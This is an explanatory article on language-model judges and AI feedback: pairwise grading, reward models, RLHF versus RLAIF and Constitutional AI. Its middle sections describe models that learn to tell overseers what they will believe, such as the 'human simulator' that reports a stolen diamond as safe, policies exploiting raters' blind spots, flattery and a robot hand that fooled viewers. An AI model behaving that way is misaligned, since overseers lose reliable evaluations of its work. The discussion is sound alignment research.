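# Language-model judges and AI feedback as simulations of human evaluators

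## What model judges and AI feedback are

A model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score or picks the better answer. Human raters, such as crowdworkers or experts, used to do this work by reading the answers and recording which they preferred. Developers used their verdicts to find out which of two systems was better and to train the next version to write more of what raters liked. Language models now provide a large share of the verdicts for both purposes. Their verdicts are usually called AI feedback, especially when they are used for training.

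*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name, LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model). The researchers wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests that have many good answers, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Counting the words an answer shares with a reference text is little use for such requests, and human rating was slow and expensive. So they used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of human raters.

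### One comparison from start to finish

PRISM is a public collection of human judgments on answers from many models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of answers from PRISM as its running example. The user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The first answer, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The second, from GPT-4, gives Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises the user to check a recent source. The user chose the second answer.

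A model judge does the same job from a written prompt. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, reprints the template that Zheng and colleagues used. The template contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, to weigh factors including helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question comes next, then the two answers, labeled A and B. The model must first write a short explanation, then finish with A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. On the South African pair, a verdict that matched the person's would end in B.

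Zheng and colleagues print a real verdict by GPT-4 on two answers to a question about economics. The user asked what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained for conversation, repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, wrote three paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 judged LLaMA's answer repetitive and Vicuna's relevant and accurate, and it preferred Vicuna's.

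Most people would probably pick the same answer, but the praise for accuracy is wrong. In Vicuna's first example, mortgage and credit card rates rise when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but such purchases usually push bond prices up and interest rates down.

### Quality, the human verdict and the model verdict

An answer's quality, a human rater's verdict on it and a model judge's verdict on it are three different quantities. Most studies of model judges compare the two verdicts, because both are recorded and quality usually isn't. A judge that matches its human raters perfectly will repeat any mistakes they make, and a judge can be right when it disagrees with a rater who is tired.

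The South African question has a factual answer, since Zuma left office in 2018, but many prompts don't. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. It excluded two models from part of the analysis because the order of the answers affected their verdicts too much. On a pair about home workouts, the remaining 19 split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. Yet all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. The judges agreed on how the answers differed but split on which was better because they weighted those differences differently.

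People showed the same pattern in a small companion study, in which seven raters judged 21 pairs of answers that the models had disagreed on. Any two raters agreed on the winner 57.6 percent of the time and on individual attributes 92.8 percent of the time. The sample is too small to be more than suggestive, but when no fact settles which answer is better, quality can depend on a set of priorities, and someone has to choose whose priorities to use.

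That account doesn't explain every disagreement. When two model judges picked different winners, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent of the time about which was more factually accurate. So some of the disagreements are about facts, and in those at least one judge is wrong.

### Pairs, scores and rubrics

In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. This is the standard format for preference data, and it suits raters because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Its drawback is that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of systems, so a full comparison of 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings for every question.

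Scoring one answer at a time avoids this. In Lambert's example of a five-point scale, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. But single scores can miss small differences between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

A rubric breaks the grade into separate checks. An example in Lambert is for grading answers to a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Five of its ten items are hard rules, for instance that the answer names exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles about clarity and style. Some rubrics give each item a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes. A language model often writes the rubric as well as applying it.

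A judge can also receive a correct solution to grade against. This matters most in mathematics, where a judge may accept a wrong answer to a problem that it can solve when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. They report that it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

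These formats convert into one another. Developers can turn scores into preferences by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. Some human raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly discard the strength before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

### From preferences to training

A pile of verdicts about particular pairs can't directly train a model that will write new answers. Developers first need a way to score any answer at all, and the usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

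P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, the gap is 1 whether all the raters were mildly unsure or two groups had firm, opposite preferences.

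A reward model learns these scores. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs in which a rater has marked a winner. For each pair the training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the model already scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the loser 1 point higher, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. After training on many pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

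Reinforcement learning comes next. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process can wander into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the policy maximizes

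average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Developers estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by sampling answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. If training has made typical answers about 7.4 times as probable, the divergence is about 2, and with τ set at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.2 off the reward.

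When people supply the preference labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formulas are the same whoever supplies the labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the preferred answer or grades the policy's answers directly, for example against a rubric. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between answers using written principles.

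In either version, training optimizes the policy against an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Reward overoptimization is training past the point where the stand-in's score keeps rising but quality by the real standard falls. A policy might learn to write long, confident answers that score well but don't help anyone. Lambert describes an early experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. This check is useful but partial, because an error common to both halves of the data would raise both scores. The drift penalty slows overoptimization but doesn't prevent it, and Lambert considers the problem unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

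### Why models took over, and how far

An obvious reason to use a model instead of human evaluators is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $100,000 or more from people and under $1,000 from a model.

List prices support the one-cent figure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models priced in April 2026 at $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the instructions, question and two answers total 1,500 tokens, reading them costs between about 0.02 and 0.75 cents. Asking twice, with the answers swapped to offset order effects, doubles that. Providers also charge for output, so a judge that reasons at length before its verdict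 costs more, and the total can exceed one cent.

Human labels are also slow to collect. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers may have to book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead. Preference labels work best on answers from the current version of the policy, which keeps changing, so slow labels can be out of date when they arrive. A model can label a new batch the same day. This speed is useful only if the model's verdicts are good, and Lambert says models became usable as judges with GPT-4's class. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

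Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, so averaging many labels reduces it. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels from a judge that favors long answers won't remove that preference. "Low bias" is a relative term, since Lambert also warns that human raters reward flattery and length.

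Research papers on text generation now use model judges more often than human evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers from four conferences. The share that used a model judge rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent between 2020 and 2025. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. The survey itself used language models to read the papers. On a sample of 110, their answer on whether a paper used a model judge matched the human annotators' 95 percent of the time.

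Companies use human review more often than model judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluating systems in use or on trial, 74 percent relied on human checking, 52 percent on a model judge and 39 percent on both. All the interviewed teams that used model judges also kept human review. Some sent low-confidence cases to experts and spot-checked a sample of the rest. The survey sample is small, but *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by the software vendor LangChain, also found human review more common. Among organizations that run evaluations, 59.8 percent used human review and 53.3 percent used model judges.

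Lambert describes RLAIF as a default method in the published literature and advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. He also reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and model labels used to train the latest models is not public.

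## In what sense a model judge simulates a human evaluator

When a model judge picks the same answer as a human rater, we can't tell from the match how the model reached its verdict. In the Federal Reserve example, GPT-4 praised Vicuna's answer for accuracy even though the answer had interest rates moving the wrong way. At least three explanations fit that verdict. Perhaps GPT-4 was predicting what raters would say, and most raters would have missed the mistake too. Perhaps it was following the instruction to weigh accuracy, but did so badly. Or perhaps its training had led it to favor organized answers with clear examples.

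There are at least three accounts of what a model judge does. On the prediction account, it estimates what a human rater would say. On the written-standard account, it applies the criteria in its prompt as a competent person would. On the own-standards account, it applies standards that formed during its training, which may differ from both the raters' and the prompt's.

The accounts imply different responses when a judge and a rater disagree. If the judge is meant to predict the rater's verdict, every disagreement is the judge's error. If it is meant to apply a written standard, the rater may be wrong, and someone should check the answer against the criteria. If it is applying its own standards, the disagreement may come from values that nobody chose, and rewriting the prompt may not remove it.

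### How training could produce each kind of judge

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human text. Much of that text is evaluation, such as book reviews, teachers' comments and arguments on forums. A model can more easily predict how a hostile review continues if it represents what reviewers dislike. Pretraining therefore teaches the model what people say about good and bad writing, and what they mean by words such as "clear" and "helpful".

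Preference training can turn this knowledge into predictions of human judgments, most clearly in reward models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes reward modeling as supervised learning that imitates human evaluations. The loss contains the raters' choices and no separate term for quality. Some prompted judges are also designed to predict human judgments. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator of human feedback, adds noise to its judges' verdicts to make them resemble those of a pool of people.

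Researchers instruct most prompted judges, including those in Constitutional AI, to apply a written standard rather than predict which answer a human rater would choose. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and the MT-Bench template that Lambert reprints contains an instruction to evaluate quality objectively and makes no reference to human raters. Researchers then usually score the judge by its agreement with human raters, which treats its judgments as predictions of theirs.

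A model can keep standards of its own even when developers train it only to predict labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained reward models on different base models, including Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. To look for differences in values, they scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a prompt and analyzed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with tools from psycholinguistics. The reward models differed systematically by base model, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the base models already gave to words. This is probably because preference labels determine the scores only for answers similar to those in the data, so the scores for other answers depend on what the model learned earlier.

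The MT-Bench template lists six qualities, including accuracy, creativity and depth, but gives no weights. So to weight them, a judge that follows the template faithfully must also rely on either an estimate of what people care about or its own training.

### What evidence would tell them apart

The most direct test is to ask a model, in separate prompts, which answer in each pair most human raters would choose and which answer it considers better itself. If the first prompt's verdicts match raters' choices more closely than the second's, the model has information about raters that it doesn't use when it gives its own view. The test needs pairs on which raters tend to make mistakes, such as a confident wrong answer next to a clumsy correct one, because both prompts should produce the same choice on easy pairs.

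Even this test has a weakness, because a model asked for its own view might still produce what a person would write in reply. Since a language model's "preference" is often unclear, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines it as the answer the model picks when shown a prompt with both answers and asked which it prefers, as a person would be asked. This definition lets the paper compare model and human annotators, but it leaves open what produced the model's choice.

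Systematic disagreement with people is more informative, at least about prediction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human raters and a model judge compared pairs of stories, one by a reasoning model, which works through a task at length before answering, and one by a model without that step. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2 percent of the time, while the judge preferred it 98.3 percent of the time.

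This gap alone doesn't refute the prediction account. If 55 percent of raters favored the reasoning model on every pair, a judge predicting a randomly chosen rater's choice should pick the reasoning model every time. But on stories by DeepSeek's models, the judge matched people's overall preference only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It was either predicting these raters very badly or doing something else. The judge had agreed closely with people in the earlier setting for which researchers developed the rating scale, but that agreement didn't carry over to these stories.

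A judge can also depart from its written instructions. *prior prejudice*, a University of Illinois project, tested how persuasive 15 models rated short texts on a scale from 1 to 7. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, models rated a one-sentence assertion that fitted their trained beliefs up to 3.4 points higher than an opposing assertion with the same structure. People may well share this bias, so a model that shows it could still be imitating them faithfully. The project therefore fine-tuned a model using a fictional character, which produced a six-point swing in ratings, the full width of the scale. This swing is hard to explain as a prediction of human ratings, because the training changed the model but not human opinion.

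A judge can reach different verdicts on the same rule depending on which other rules it is given, which is another difficulty for the written-standard account. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges found that an answer broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then with the rule inside a longer list. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The answer called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to contact a medical professional. Given only a rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke it. When it checked the same answer against 57 rules at once, including that one, it found no violation.

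When a model's judgments were inconsistent, the one made with the longer list was almost always more lenient, and these inconsistencies became more common as the list grew, for every model tested. Asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A human reviewer might also skim past one rule among 57, so the failure could be quite humanlike, even though the model still didn't apply the standard as written.

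In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different characters, meaning the dispositions and values instilled by training, score the same stories. The scores varied with the judge's character. Favoritism seems to explain little of this, because judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a model family also didn't help a judge recognize which character had written a story.

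The likely human ratings of a story don't depend on which model is judging it, so a judge that accurately predicted those ratings and did nothing else would give the same scores before and after character training. Garg's result therefore counts against pure prediction, but it doesn't fully distinguish between the other two accounts. A stern character and a warm one might both try to apply the same criterion but interpret it differently. Character training might also change which kind of person the model imitates.

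Garg was interested in models that supervise other models. Earlier experiments suggest that a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can, which would make a closely related model an attractive monitor. But that monitor may also share the supervised model's values and blind spots. Developers now train character deliberately, and if character affects scores, they are also choosing a grading standard, perhaps unintentionally.

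Replacing a judge with a newer version can have a similar effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Scores can then change simply because the judge has changed. Some of that change may come from a better judge catching more mistakes, so it's weaker evidence for private standards than Garg's experiment.

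Pure prediction seems the least plausible of the three accounts for prompted judges. It is more likely that a judge applies the written standard roughly, and that its own training determines much of what the standard leaves open and sometimes overrides the standard. Reward models are closer to pure prediction because developers train them only to predict, but even they keep traces of their base models.

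### The human simulator

Even perfect prediction can be a problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that has information its human evaluators lack. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, so people judge its plans by what a camera will show. The system contains a predictor, which forecasts the camera's picture after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing image of it on the camera. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

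Developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, then hope it also answers honestly in cases people can't follow.

At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's model of the room into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. The human simulator uses the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. Both give the same answer when the video is accurate. But if a thief has taken the diamond and the video still shows it in place,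 the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters match the labels when the humans are right, so the labels can't distinguish them. When the humans are mistaken, the labels favor the human simulator. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 computer programs as correct or incorrect, and passes 50 faulty ones because they contain a kind of bug she can't spot. A judge that reports every bug it detects will match 950 labels, while a judge that has learned her blind spot will match all 1,000, so training to match the labels rewards learning the blind spot. More labels from the same engineer only reinforce this. Random mistakes do less damage, because a judge can't learn to reproduce errors that have no pattern.

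*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. In the paper, an answer is honest if the model considers it the most probable one given what the model has observed. During training, the model gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a model that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator needn't be human, so the results also cover a model trained on another model's verdicts.

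The first theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern. In that case, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, and none is honest. The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform equally well. The second theorem shows that this risk exists, but not how likely it is.

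Real training methods do have tendencies of that kind, and the hopeful reply depends on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of correct code, it may learn to report whether code is correct more easily than whether a particular engineer would notice a fault. The paper also cites experiments in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's labels, corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. It did so more reliably when researchers first trained it further on text related to the task, which presumably made the right concept easier to find.

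The strong model also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect this wherever a mistake follows a simple rule that accounts for many labels. "Agree with the user" is such a rule, and models trained on human approval often learn it. So a model is more likely to copy an evaluator's mistakes when they are simpler to describe than the truth. This makes a reward for flattery hard to correct, while scattered misunderstandings of a difficult subject should be easier.

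Their own proposal is to describe the evaluator in the prompt during training, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. In one experiment, a small model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for rightly rejecting a wrong answer was always 1, while the reward for wrongly accepting one varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all.

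With that label, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels. The improvement was unreliable, since in three of the nine training runs the model kept the original model's tendency to agree. The test was also fairly easy, because the reward already favored the truth whenever a wrong acceptance earned less than 1. The model had to extend a pattern from fairly strict evaluators to a completely strict one, rather than discover the truth from feedback that always favored error. Even so, the result suggests that a model can learn to distinguish what a particular evaluator will accept from what is correct, and that a prompt can sometimes elicit one instead of the other.

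Whether a model judge should simulate human evaluators depends on what its verdicts are for. If a company wants to predict which of two chatbots its customers will like, the judge should reproduce the customers' judgments, including their mistakes. But a faithful simulation of the company's reviewers would not help it find faults they miss, because the simulation would miss them too. Judges are usually measured by their agreement with human raters, so a perfect simulation would get a perfect score, and a judge that caught the missed faults would score lower.

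### Whether a rich model of people helps

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for building some AI systems that model people as little as possible. It is about general AI systems, not model judges in particular. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking whether they approve. A model of human approval belongs with the procedures, so a system that optimizes for approval can overfit to it and stop tracking what people want.

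Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. Its developers test it on imaginary cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system produced them without any model of people, their apparent quality is fairly strong evidence that they are good. But if it did model people, the designs may be partly suited to winning approval. The developers can't easily tell, because they rely on human judgment to check the designs, and the system has modeled that judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as higher mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, which means that knowing one reveals more about the other and the audit is less independent.

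A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and all the good ones look good to the reviewers. If 10 percent of the bad designs also look good, then a design that passes review has about a 91 percent chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of people raises that 10 percent to 60 percent, the chance falls to about 63 percent, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

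Leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If developers reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system until the designs look better, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts only when people audit and revise the system, whereas a system with a model of approval can optimize against it all the time. They compare this to the difference between studying a subject for an exam and studying past papers. Both raise the score, but a high score is weaker evidence of knowledge when the student has studied past papers.

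The opposing argument is that AI feedback works because the model already understands human standards. A judge with no model of people couldn't use "helpful" as a criterion, so developers would have to spell out everything that makes an answer helpful, and they would leave things out. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit specifications tend to omit things people care about, that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, and that even a transit problem contains information about the people who will ride. They also describe training on human text and video as a likely route to human models, so a language-model judge could never realistically have avoided them.

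Both sides have a point because "a model of people" includes knowledge of what people value, which helps a judge apply their standards, and of what they fail to notice, which helps a system get past their checks. Models learn both from human text, and nobody has a reliable way to teach them only the first. Knowledge of what people miss becomes more dangerous when developers train a policy against the judge. If the judge has copied its raters' blind spots, the policy can learn to exploit them, and a final review by similar raters may approve the result.

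Casper and colleagues mention a physical example of this, in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. A contact sensor on the object would have detected the failure, but another person watching the same images probably wouldn't have. For model judges, the equivalent of the sensor is a check that doesn't rely on a reader's impression, such as running the code or looking up a cited source. Such checks are available for only some tasks, and judging a poem isn't one of them.

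Replacing human raters with a model doesn't supply that independence either. Casper and colleagues note that AI feedback still depends on people, because the models learn from human-generated data and people write the prompts and decide how to use the verdicts. Models also add failures of their own, such as being fooled by hostile inputs that wouldn't fool a person, and many models can share the same weakness. In three sets of experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of the time. They conclude that AI feedback can't completely solve alignment, because developers must first make sure that the model giving the feedback is aligned.

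## How model verdicts become a training signal

Developers who use RLAIF either fit a reward model to a judge's preference labels or have the judge score the policy's answers during training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers fitted a reward model to a model's verdicts on harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels of which answers were harmful. They started with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behavior and had a language model write 140,335 more.

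In the first stage, the model corrects itself. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random. These principles make up the "constitution", which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

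In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the judge, receives the conversation, one principle and the answers, labeled A and B. Under one such principle, the judge must decide which answer is less harmful and pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge therefore has to predict what a person would say, though an ideal person rather than a crowdworker. The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to A and B as the label, so a pair might be labeled 80 percent A and 20 percent B.

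They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture. Model verdicts made up about 57 percent of the comparisons, including every comparison about harm. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to a win or loss. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually settled firmly on one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers then forced them into the range from 40 to 60 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99 percent label corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the reward model's scores, while a 60 percent label corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

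Crowdworkers found the finished assistant less harmful than assistants trained by RLHF at a similar level of helpfulness. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the RLHF assistants had learned from human labels collected under an older standard. For those labels, Anthropic had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. AI feedback makes it easier to change standards in this way, since developers can rewrite a principle and relabel the data without hiring raters again.

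### From two token probabilities to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared AI labels with human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The main judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of the time, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

For summaries, the prompt first defines a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as the instructions for human raters do. The post and two summaries come next. The judge explains which summary is better, and the researchers add this explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers look up the probability of each, rather than having the model write one, and rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to 1.

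Researchers then repeat the process with the summaries swapped and average the results, because the judge may favor one position. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 75 percent when A comes first and 55 percent when it comes second. The average is 65 percent, so the pair gets what researchers call a soft label, 65 percent A and 35 percent B.

To train a reward model on soft labels, Lee and colleagues use a loss that counts both possible winners, each weighted by its share p or 1 − p:

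loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When p is 1, this reduces to the ordinary loss for a pair with a clear winner, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. When p is 0.65, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.62 and rises if the gap widens further. The reward model therefore learns the judge's confidence as well as its choice.

The policy then learns through REINFORCE, an older and fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a full answer, and the reward model scores it. A second network, the value model, predicts the score from the text so far. If the value model predicted 0.2 and the answer scored 0.8, the algorithm makes the tokens in that answer more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.6. If the answer scored below the prediction, its tokens become less likely. The objective here also includes a penalty for drifting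 from the starting model, which gets 5 percent of the weight.

Because the policy keeps changing, a reward model trained on its early answers can go stale. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. For every answer that the policy writes, the judge receives a prompt asking for a score from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability P(i) of each possible score i and compute

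score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The researchers then rescale the average score to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives an answer a 20 percent chance of a 6, a 50 percent chance of a 7 and a 30 percent chance of an 8, the average before rescaling is 7.1. If the chances of 6 and 8 are swapped, it is 6.9. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so the average shows a difference that a single written score would not. The judge must run on every answer during training, so the researchers used the small PaLM 2 XS to save computing time.

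### What human raters made of the results

Lee and colleagues had people evaluate the trained policies, with three raters for each item. The baseline was always the model before reinforcement learning. The models are old and weak by current standards, but few studies have compared human and AI labels this directly.

| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels | Reward model's accuracy on human choices (AI labels / human labels) | Human evaluation of the policy (RLAIF / RLHF) |
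|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% / 79.3% | preferred to baseline 71% / 73% |
| Helpful conversation | 69.1% | 67.8% / 76.0% | preferred to baseline 63% / 64% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% / 72.1% | answers rated harmless 88% / 76% |

Raters chose the RLAIF policy over the RLHF policy 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent of the time on helpful conversation, where the result wasn't significantly different from half. RLAIF did clearly better than RLHF on harmless conversation, and the baseline's harmless rate was only 64 percent.

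Length accounts for some of the gain on summaries. Both trained policies produced summaries about a fifth longer than the baseline's, and people tend to like longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, RLAIF's win rate over the baseline dropped from 71 to 59 percent and RLHF's from 73 to 61 percent, so the two methods remained close.

Lee and colleagues measured the 78 percent agreement on summaries only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those pairs are probably easier. The figure is therefore hard to compare with an earlier estimate that human raters agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time on this dataset.

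Raters preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to the baseline's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a policy trained through a reward model that learned from the same small judge. Combining human and AI labels didn't help in the one setup tested.

### How lower agreement can give a safer policy

Oddly, the policy trained on the judge's verdicts was the more harmless one, even though the judge disagreed with the human labels on more than a quarter of the pairs and the reward model trained on its verdicts was slightly worse at predicting people's choices.

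Part of the answer may be that agreement with human labels isn't the same as accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of answers, one answer is clearly more harmful in 700 pairs, and both are equally safe in the other 300. Human raters each spot the harmful answer in 85 percent of the clear pairs and the judge in 95 percent, all make mistakes independently, and all pick at random when both answers are safe. The judge and a human rater will then agree on about 72 percent of the 1,000 pairs, even though the judge is better at recognizing harm. Two human raters will agree on only about 67 percent.

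The effect of labeling errors also depends on whether they are noise or bias. Suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong at random. The better answer is still preferred in 70 percent of similar pairs, so the reward model scores it higher, with a gap of about 0.85. Now suppose only 10 percent of the labels are wrong, but the errors fall on exactly the pairs that compare a canned refusal with a careful explanation. A reward model trained on these labels will score canned refusals higher than careful explanations. The policy can write a canned refusal to almost any prompt, so it may learn to do so everywhere.

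Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that training can tolerate a lot of error if the error is mostly noise. The small judge, PaLM 2 XS, matched human labels on the summaries only 62.7 percent of the time. Raters still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68 percent of the time. The rate for the large judge's policy was 71 percent, but the difference was not significant and disappeared after the correction for length. The small judge often changed its verdict when the order of the summaries was swapped. Averaging over both orders turns many of those verdicts into labels near 50 percent, which have little influence on the reward model.

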